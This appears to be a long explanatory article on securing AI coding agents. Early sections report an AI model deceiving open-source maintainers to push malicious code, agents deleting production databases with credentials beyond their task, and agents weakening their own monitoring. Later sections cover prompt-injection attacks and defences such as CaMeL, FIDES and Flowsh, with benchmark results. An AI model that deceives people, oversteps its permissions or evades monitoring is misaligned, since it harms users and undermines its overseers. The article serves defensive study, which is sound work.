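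Mythos 5 created a GitHub account, submitted the malicious code as a pull request and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human. An outside developer used a sandbox to run other code the model had uploaded, and warned the maintainers. The model then used a second account to vouch for the change. AISI adds that the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and that it planted hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants. A maintainer refused the pull request. The model was still pressing the maintainers to accept it when it reached its token limit, which ended the run.

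AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and it acknowledges that this partly enabled the behaviour. The run is therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial agent would do the same. It is still good evidence of what a maintainer may face, since a criminal could also run a model without safeguards.

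### Why the model kept going

Both organisations later replayed the run without real internet access. AISI's researchers stopped the model just before it submitted the code and edited its notes to make clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The model continued in every sample they observed, even with 16 such edits. When asked directly, it usually agreed that the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped all but 3 of 25 attacks.

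AISI suspects that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it often took a CLAUDE.md file in the repository as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers routinely use such files. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and hypothesises a kind of momentum, in which the model takes its earlier steps as proof that someone has approved its course (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*).

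The timing in Anthropic's replays fits this explanation. When replayed from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited its reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, a similar correction made little difference, and the model stopped in only 5% of replays. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has been proved. Under either one, a maintainer who tells such an agent that it has reached a real person is unlikely to make it stop.

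In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Opus 5.5. The figure for Astra is hard to interpret because Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fake. Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

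When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in these scenarios, the reasons given in its output were mostly practical obstacles, such as trouble creating a GitHub account. Sign-up checks are therefore worth having, even though the model got past them in July.

### What stopped the malicious code

The model's fake accounts could pressure the maintainer, but they couldn't approve the pull request. SLSA likewise lets untrusted people review a change but not approve it. If the project had merged changes after enough favourable comments from anyone, the second account would have counted as a vote.

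Everything else depended on the maintainer's judgement. AISI observes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A two-person rule would have widened that margin, because the model would have had to deceive a second maintainer. Many small projects have only one maintainer, but they can still refuse to discuss merges by private email or to run a stranger's code outside a sandbox, and they can close a pull request when new accounts start pressing for it.

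Copilot signs its commits, names the developer who requested the work and links to a log of the session, so a reviewer can see where the code came from. But Mythos 5 presented itself as a human, so a project that gives extra scrutiny only to pull requests marked as AI-written would have missed its pull request. Projects should therefore apply the same scrutiny to every stranger's work.

### When a pull request is a boundary

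A pull request is a real boundary if rejecting it leaves the protected code and systems unchanged. For the shop's refund fix, Copilot must be able to write only to its own branch, the pipeline must wait for a person's approval, and no token may let the agent publish or deploy by another route. Cline's production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone with its publishing token could publish without it.

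The person who decides whether to approve a change must also be able to refuse it. A colleague with 30 agent-written changes to approve before a release can technically refuse them but is unlikely to. If two developers routinely approve changes from each other's agents without reading the code, they formally satisfy the two-person rule, but either of them could get a malicious change through.

In those conditions the pull request is mainly a record of who requested the change, which agent wrote it and what to undo. That may be all the team needs for a correction to the shop's help pages, which anyone can reverse in a minute. It isn't enough for a change that sends customers' data somewhere or pays out money, because reverting the code doesn't bring back the data or the money.

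To test whether code written by Copilot can reach production without a colleague reading it, a team can give one developer permission to try with a harmless change. If the attempt succeeds, the team can find the route in the log and close it before someone else uses it.

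## Agents with production credentials: PocketOS and Amazon Kiro

An agent that holds a credential for a company's hosting service can change production without opening a pull request. Agents did this at PocketOS, a small software company, and reportedly at Amazon. No attacker was involved in either case. Each agent was trying to fix a problem and deleted something customers were using.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

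PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database with Railway, a hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

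The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used a single request to Railway's API to delete the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

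### What the token could do

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane says nothing in Railway's set-up process warned that the token could also delete volumes. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to everything in the account, the broadest level Railway offers.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment, such as staging. Crane was therefore wrong about environments but may have been right about operations, since Abdelwahab describes operation-level permissions only for outside apps that a user signs in to. A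 token for the production environment would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but it might still have been able to delete the production database. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to set up a token on Railway gave it more access than the job required.

Someone who deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard has to confirm the deletion, and Railway then waits 48 hours before erasing the data. Deletions through the API had no confirmation step or waiting period. This was known behaviour. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

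Railway had put its safeguards in its graphical interface, which the agent did not use. Cline's approval rule for production releases had a similar gap. A safeguard against deletion belongs in the code that performs the deletion, so that it applies however the deletion is requested.

### What Railway recovered

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. The backups PocketOS relied on were in the same volume as the database, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups.

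Railway recovered the database. Leib (2026) reported on 30 April, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that both Crane and Railway said the data was back. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up its own. The API call had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored.

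Accounts that call the loss permanent are therefore wrong, but the recovery came too late for the rental companies that needed their bookings on Saturday. A backup is much less useful to a customer who can't find or restore it without the provider's help.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now applies to deletions through the API as well. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

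### Two accounts of the Kiro interruption

Kiro is Amazon's coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked it to an interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Standard carried Reuters' summary of the report. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption affected a system that customers used and lasted 13 hours.

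According to The Stack, a technology news site, the Financial Times relied on accounts from four Amazon employees. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, the employees also said that the AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them and that no second approval was required.

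Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected.

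These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The clearest factual dispute is over a second outage, which the employees also attributed to AI and which Amazon says never affected AWS. Logs of what Kiro proposed and who approved it would resolve most of the remaining disagreements, but The Stack notes that Amazon publishes a full post-mortem for only about one incident a year.

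### Where the control belongs

Amazon blames the interruption on the role Kiro used, not on Kiro's judgement. This explanation is convenient for a company that sells Kiro, but it is also more useful for designing a defence. The remedy is to narrow the role, rather than to improve the model or supervise it more closely. Anyone or anything using that role could have deleted the environment, so the role needed fixing however good the model was.

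Amazon's argument is weaker where Amazon says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. That is true, but it would probably happen less often. An engineer might hold an overly broad role for years without deleting an environment to fix a small fault, because the engineer knows what depends on it. Abdelwahab makes the same point about Railway. People know that staging and production are different even when the API treats them alike, but an agent may be wrong about what it is deleting. Permissions that a company could tolerate for its staff may therefore be too broad for an agent given the same access.

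After the December event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. That makes sense under either account, because a second person could question an excessive role or a drastic plan. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

Amazon gave a similar explanation in March, when it disputed reports that AI-written code had caused outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, saw the two corrections as a sign that Amazon was "coping" rather than informing. That may be so, but Amazon's admission about the broader impact is the most useful part of either correction, because a company can limit the impact of a mistake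 before agreeing on who made it.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

PocketOS had written safety rules into its project configuration, and Cursor had its own in the system prompt. When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is good evidence that the model had the rules in its context, but weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked for an explanation writes a plausible one and has no reliable record of what led to its earlier choice.

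One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is far more destructive than any of that rule's examples, but it isn't a Git command. A careful colleague would have understood the rule's purpose, though no written list can name every dangerous command in advance.

The instruction "Do not touch production" would have had a different weakness, because it works only when the model correctly identifies what it is about to change. In its explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, it could have deleted the production database while believing it was obeying the instruction.

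If the token had lacked access to production, Railway would have refused the request regardless of what the agent believed. Crane similarly concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". They are still worth writing, since a model that usually follows them will make fewer mistakes, but they are not reliable enough to protect the only copy of a database.

Testing the model has the same limit. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane in reply that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that Railway had "evals" for this. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but Railway would have learned little from them about Cursor's agent.

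### How a valid token hides a mistake

Railway's API received a valid token and a request that the token permitted. Nothing in the request showed that the user had asked for a different job, or that PocketOS had created the token for web addresses. Abdelwahab says the API responded as it would have to a deployment script.

*Back to the Future*, published by the US standards agency NIST in August 2026, warns that tokens of this kind don't prove identity. A server that receives one can check what the holder may do, but not who the holder is or whether anyone wanted the action.

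This also makes mistakes harder to find afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how an attacker who misuses a trusted agent leaves audit logs that look legitimate. An agent's mistake leaves the same kind of log. At PocketOS, the log would have shown the customer's token deleting the customer's own volume. Crane found out quickly because the product stopped working, but if an agent deleted last year's invoices, a company might not notice until its accountant asked for them.

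### An identity for each agent and task

The first control is to stop agents from using a person's login. Suppose the online shop has one agent that repairs its staging database and another that manages its web addresses. If both use the developer's account, everything they do appears in the log under the developer's name, and the shop can't cut off one agent without locking out the developer and the other agent.

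The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. They also recommend keeping a registry of these identities and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. NIST adds that an agent's permissions should be tied to the person or system operating it. The shop's log could then show which agent acted, for which task and on whose behalf.

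A separate identity for each task lets the shop end the agent's access when the task ends, but it doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do before then. An agent with its own name and full access to the account could still have deleted the PocketOS database, although the log would have been clearer.

### Credentials from a broker

The second control is a credential broker, a separate service that holds the powerful credentials and gives out weaker ones. When the shop's agent needs to change a web address, it requests access from the broker. The broker checks the agent's identity and current task against rules the shop has written, then issues a credential that can change addresses for one service and expires after 15 minutes. If the agent tries to delete a volume with that credential, the hosting company rejects the request.

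When a hosting company doesn't offer credentials that narrow, the broker can keep the broad token and make the request itself, accepting only address changes from the agent. Project Navi proposed this kind of design in a submission to NIST, with the untrusted agent, the broker and the program that performs privileged actions in three separate containers.

NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires anyone using a token to prove that they hold a matching private key. A thief who copies only the token from a log or a configuration file can't use it. The technique would help less against an agent on the developer's own computer if the key is also stored there.

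A broker has drawbacks. Someone has to write its rules and update them when the work changes, and a team under pressure may let every agent do everything. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds the credentials the team took away from everyone else.

A broker also does not remove tokens that already exist. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it. NIST expects agents to find orphaned credentials of this kind, which people created and forgot. Cline had adopted short-lived credentials for publishing, but an old token still worked. A team that installs a broker should revoke the tokens that the broker replaces, and a sandbox can hide any that have to stay on the computer.

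Railway's tool server for agents is close to a broker. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can access, and the agent's tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. Abdelwahab adds that an agent can't "go rogue" because the server has a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because in GitLost the agent leaked a private file using only the tools its owner had allowed.

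### Separate accounts for staging and production

Railway lets customers separate staging from production within a project, but a token for the whole account can reach both. It is safer to put production in its own account and keep that account's credentials off the computers where agents do staging work. An agent that mistook production for staging would then get an error instead of deleting live data.

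This is somewhat less convenient, because the team has to keep two sets of settings in sync and a developer investigating a production fault has to switch accounts deliberately. The shop should also avoid copying real customer data into staging, because an agent that can only reach staging could still leak it.

### Deletion that waits

Separate accounts don't help when an agent has a legitimate reason to work in production, so deletion there should also be reversible. Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving the action by text message. However, an agent could type the name itself. Approval from a person's phone would meet the requirement, but a script that deletes old test volumes overnight would then have to wait for someone to approve it.

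Railway's delay avoids this problem. Scripts keep working as before, and a person has 48 hours to undo a mistake. But if the agent's credential can cancel the delay or erase the data early, the delay protects the data no better than an instruction to the agent would.

Someone also has to notice the deletion before the recovery window closes. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. If the agent had deleted something that nobody uses at weekends, a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday, before the staff returned to work. A week would be safer for production data, but the company would have to pay for the extra storage and would need a faster, human-approved way to erase data immediately when required.

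A delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect the data inside them. An agent with the database password could empty every table without deleting the volume.

### Backups beyond the credential's reach

The last control in the sequence is a backup that the agent's credential can't delete or overwrite. The backup should be in a different account, and the backup program's credential should be able to add new copies but not remove old ones. This is the control to set up first, because it is cheap and works whatever caused the loss, including an attack, a faulty script or an engineer's mistake.

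The age of the newest copy matters as much as its location. If the shop takes 400 orders a day, restoring a 90-day-old backup loses about 36,000 orders, while restoring last night's loses at most 400. The shop should also practise restoring its backups. The token apparently couldn't access Railway's disaster backups, but Crane didn't know whether they could be used, so PocketOS started again from a three-month-old copy.

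### The blast radius of one token

Suppose the shop's hosting account contains three projects: the shop, a warehouse system and a staff rota. Each project has a staging and a production environment, and each environment has one database, so there are six databases, three of them live. The agent's job is to change the live shop's web address. The hosting company can limit an ordinary token to a single environment but not to particular operations.

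| | Token for the whole account | Token for the shop's production environment | Broker's credential for address changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases it can delete | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Live databases among them | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| How long it works | Until someone revokes it | Until someone revokes it | 15 minutes |
| Worst single mistake | All three systems lose their data | The shop loses its data | The shop's address stops working |

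The count in the middle column is much better, but the shop could still lose its most important database. To prevent that, the shop has to limit which operations a credential allows as well as which environments it can reach. Even the broker's credential has some blast radius, because it could take the shop offline until someone restores the address.

A standing token also stays usable for longer than the broker's credentials. Over 90 days, it is available for 129,600 minutes to any agent that finds it. If the shop changes its address ten times in that period, the broker's credentials are valid for 150 minutes in total.

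Independent backups and delayed deletion would reduce the damage in the first two columns, even if the token stayed the same. If deletion were delayed, the shop could undo it and lose only the time it was offline. Nightly backups in another account would limit the loss to a day of orders.

### What government guidance recommends

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the five countries' joint guidance on 1 May, the same day Railway announced its delay. The guidance covers most of what went wrong at PocketOS. The agencies advise organisations to limit an agent to the exact resources, operations and time it needs, and to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. They also recommend checking permission at every request, since a system that checks only at start-up may keep relying on an outdated decision.

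People should approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. The agencies specify that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. At PocketOS, the agent in effect decided for itself that deleting a volume needed none.

The agencies also advise keeping agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. An employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs even though the employee has no authority over them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled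 their own monitoring*, 2026). This is another reason to keep safeguards outside an agent's write access.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already ignore it, and it wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS, because most people would consider a routine job in staging low-risk. The danger came from a credential unrelated to the job, so a team has to assess everything the agent could find as well as its task.

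NIST's own work is at an earlier stage, and it has not yet finished a guideline. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project in February. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE is still asking for comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

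In its August article, NIST is more sceptical of human approval than the five countries' agencies are, because of the same approval fatigue that Anthropic found among Claude Code's users. A team can reconcile the two positions by saving human approval for the few actions it can't undo and using narrow credentials and delays for the rest.

NIST argues that most of the necessary standards already exist. OAuth 2.0 lets one service give another limited access, SPIFFE gives programs their own identities, and Rich Authorization Requests let a program request a specific permission instead of a broad category. A hosting company that adopted Rich Authorization Requests could offer a token that can only change web addresses, which is what PocketOS thought it was creating. Until then, its customers can search their own computers for old tokens and revoke any they find.

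## CaMeL: limiting what untrusted text can decide

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do, but most useful agents still need some access that a stranger could misuse. In GitLost, the workflow's owner let the agent read private files and post public comments, and a planted issue got it to post private content publicly. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which is designed to prevent this even when the issue completely fools a model.

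### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text and the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. In CaMeL, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, the planning model writes a Python program that sets out every step. Suppose a developer at the online shop asks the agent to answer a question in a public issue, using the team's private notes on refunds. The program might look like this:

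```
issue  = read_issue(214)
notes  = read_file("refund-notes.md")
answer = quarantined_model("Answer the question", issue, notes)
post_comment(214, answer)
```

The planning model writes all four lines from the developer's request, before the issue is opened. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs them. On the third line, it passes the issue and the notes to the quarantined model, which can only return text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter stores this text in a variable, so the planning model never reads it. If the issue contains an instruction to fetch more private files, the quarantined model may return a bad answer, but it can't add a fifth line to the program.

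Even when the steps are fixed in advance, an attacker may control a value that one of them uses. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer in which every step is what the user wanted but the account number comes from the attacker. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

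*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts an email address from untrusted text. A prompt injected into that text can't change the email's subject or body, and the address keeps its untrusted tag, which a policy can check before the email is sent.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

The theory behind these tags is called information-flow control, and it is decades older than language models. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a Microsoft design called FIDES. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

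When a program or a model combines data, the result is as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one. If *I* is the integrity label and *R* the set of permitted readers, the rule is:

(*I*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*I*₂, *R*₂) = (the less trusted of *I*₁ and *I*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Only people who could read both inputs may read the result. The rule applies even if the model didn't use one of the inputs, because software can't reliably determine which words influenced the result.

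Under the policies based on these labels, an agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and may send data out only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

### The comment that the policy blocks

The table shows the labels as the shop's program runs.

| Step | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes the request | Trusted | Everyone |
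| The program reads the public issue | Untrusted | Everyone |
| The program reads the private notes | Trusted | Staff |
| The quarantined model writes an answer from both | Untrusted | Staff |
| The program tries to post the answer publicly | Blocked: everyone would receive text that only staff may read | |

Like GitHub's integrity filtering, the policy ignores wording, so it blocks a harmless answer too. The program could post the same text in a private issue, because only staff would receive it and the developer decided to post it. GitHub's software already tracks private data in a similar way, but doesn't yet enforce the last step.

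Some designs relax the policy and let private data leave if everything that influenced the decision to release it was trusted. Under this rule, known as robust declassification, the developer can deliberately publish the notes, but a stranger's issue can't make the agent publish them. The rule doesn't prevent an agent from publishing private information by mistake while carrying out a trusted person's request.

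### What an injection can still achieve

A hostile issue can still make the answer false. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that emails a user's schedule to their boss. An injected calendar entry can rewrite the whole message, though it can't change the recipient. An AI code reviewer built this way could still overlook a flaw, as the reviewers in GitInject did.

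Blocked calls can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about an agent that uses CaMeL's tags. The agent's reply always depends on private notes, so the policy always blocks it. An attacker who sees the blocked requests with their arguments can still learn about the notes, but one who sees only the name of the blocked tool learns nothing. A team that logs blocked calls in a public pipeline should therefore leave out the arguments.

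The order of an agent's actions can also leak private information, for instance if the agent opens a public ticket only when a private file mentions a fault. Costa and colleagues accept this leak in FIDES because preventing it would rule out almost any public action after the agent reads private data.

### FIDES and the AgentDojo results

FIDES's planner chooses each step after the previous one, as an ordinary agent does, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. When a tool returns data that would lower the conversation's trust, the software hides the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without opening it. If it opens the variable, the conversation becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions.

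Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks simulate office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. The table gives their results with GPT-4o, excluding attacks that the benchmark scored incorrectly. Task completion is the average across the four settings when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
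| Ordinary agent with label policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped every attack but halved the ordinary agent's usefulness. Hiding data in variables recovered only some of the loss. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Current models resist injections far better than GPT-4o did, and we can learn little about writing software from AgentDojo's office tasks. Coding agents built in 2026 provide more relevant evidence.

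### When the next step depends on the test output

The main objection to CaMeL is that a coding agent can't plan its work in advance. To fix the refund test, it has to run the test, read the error, open whichever file the error points to, edit it and try again. A program written from the developer's request alone can't include the file's name or the edit.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if different data would require different actions. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Most debugging would be data-dependent.

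Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
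| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | The content passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate isolated model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the planner handles its answers unopened | The values of those answers |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | The values the program handles |
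| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The initial action, if the prompt itself is hostile |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" uses CaMeL as its example of the "code then execute" pattern. The paper matches its patterns to ten kinds of application, and lists only the dual LLM pattern for software engineering agents.

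A planner could get around the objection by writing a loop that runs the tests, gives the output and source code to the quarantined model, applies the patch it returns, and repeats until the tests pass. The attacker still couldn't add a tool call, but the quarantined model would be making all the important decisions, and its patch could contain a backdoor. Labels would remain useful, because a policy could allow an untrusted patch into a sandbox and a pull request but keep it out of the main branch until someone reviewed it.

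### Isolated readers with typed answers

FIDES lets the planner get limited information from untrusted text without reading it. An isolated model reads the text, and the software restricts its answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no or one item from a list. FIDES adds the form to the label, so a policy can accept a decision based on an untrusted yes or no, which carries one bit of information, but reject one based on free text, which could carry new instructions.

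For the refund fix, the isolated model could read the error and return the name of one of the project's 200 files. That choice carries fewer than eight bits of information, too little to hold an instruction. The attacker could still direct the agent to the wrong file, perhaps one containing a security check that works correctly. Even a yes-or-no answer gives the attacker too much control if "yes" directly triggers something drastic, such as rolling back a release.

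The planner also loses detail. Knowing that a calculation failed in a particular file is much less useful than seeing the expected and actual amounts. Typed answers work for sorting issues or choosing which test to run next, but a person or a model has to read the error itself to write the fix.

### Re-planning with fewer privileges

Another option is to let the agent read freely and change its plan, but limit what it can do afterwards. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) built this into a coding agent system called CapScope. Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call uses only the developer's request and the project's file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. The harness then sets these as a fixed limit on what the agent can use.

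Each sub-agent then gets only part of that access. A runner can run the tests but not edit code, and a patcher can edit the relevant source file. If a poisoned test prints an official-looking instruction to replace a signing key, the runner will read it but can't make the change.

Bouras and colleagues planted injections in five places, including README files, instruction files and test output, and ran each setup 75 times.

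| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47/75 | 72/75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46/75 | 70/75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all sub-agents | 33/75 | 68/75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3/75 | 68/75 | 316 s |

Most of the benefit seems to come from giving sub-agents different permissions. The shared policy had to let every sub-agent edit source code because one of them needed to. CapScope took more than twice as long as the unrestricted agent, partly because the model kept retrying blocked actions.

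CapScope gives up some flexibility. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out a file that the agent needed to edit. Interactive approval could fix this, but would bring back permission prompts. CapScope also doesn't track secrets, and it can't protect a patcher that reads a malicious comment in a file the patcher is allowed to edit.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. An injection there can influence the job that the orchestrator gives a sub-agent, and therefore the permissions the sub-agent receives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* addresses this path by treating what one agent returns to another as untrusted data. The evidence for CapScope is also limited to one small model, qwen3.5-flash, and five short Python projects, so the large difference between the setups is more informative than the exact rates.

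### Tracking labels through shell commands

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are hard to check against CaMeL's policies in advance. For example, running a project's tests might read any file or contact any server. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) instead monitors what each command does.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, records every file the command opens and sends its web traffic through a proxy. The command's label starts from the agent's conversation and becomes stricter with each input. If the command reads a stranger's issue and then a private file, everything it produces is labeled untrusted and private. Flowsh saves these labels with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

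Flowsh stages file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then either applies them, if the policy allows, or asks the user to accept or reject them together. For example, an untrusted command can change files in the project folder but not Git hooks. Network requests can't be undone, so Flowsh checks them before they are sent.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 workplace tasks, including sorting GitHub issues and fixing bugs, and on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. They made the worst-case assumption that once hostile text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. These are the results with no one available to approve actions.

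| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Workplace tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 51/51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Sandbox based on Claude Code's settings | 3/39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Flowsh | 0/40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

For unattended work, the ordinary sandbox compares well with Flowsh, since it let only one kind of attack through and completed more tasks. Flowsh does better when someone can approve exceptions. It completed 88.2% of the workplace tasks with 1.2 approval requests per completed task, while the sandbox completed 76.5% with 5.7 requests per completed task. In 39 of 45 attacks, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so the user hadn't already clicked through a series of harmless ones. However, the simulated approver never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether the information Flowsh provides helps real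 people decide.

Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of workplace tasks that didn't combine untrusted and private data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. With approvals, it completed 21 of those 27. Label tracking therefore lets an agent do much of its work unattended, but it doesn't remove the conflict that made GitLost possible.

The labels also depend on what someone chooses to trust. Kim and colleagues labelled Terminal-Bench's own files as trusted, so those results probably overstate how well Flowsh would handle a repository full of strangers' code. They also labelled package registries as trusted. The altered Cline release came from npm, so Flowsh would have treated it as trusted under that setting.

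Flowsh also has practical limits. It stops every process when a command ends, so an agent can't leave a test server running. It gives everything from one web address the same label, although GitHub serves both strangers' issues and a company's private code. Completed tasks took 17–34% longer than they did without restrictions.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A team can apply a much simpler version of these ideas without labelling any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) considers three properties of an agent: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), allows an agent at most two of these in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval,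 according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

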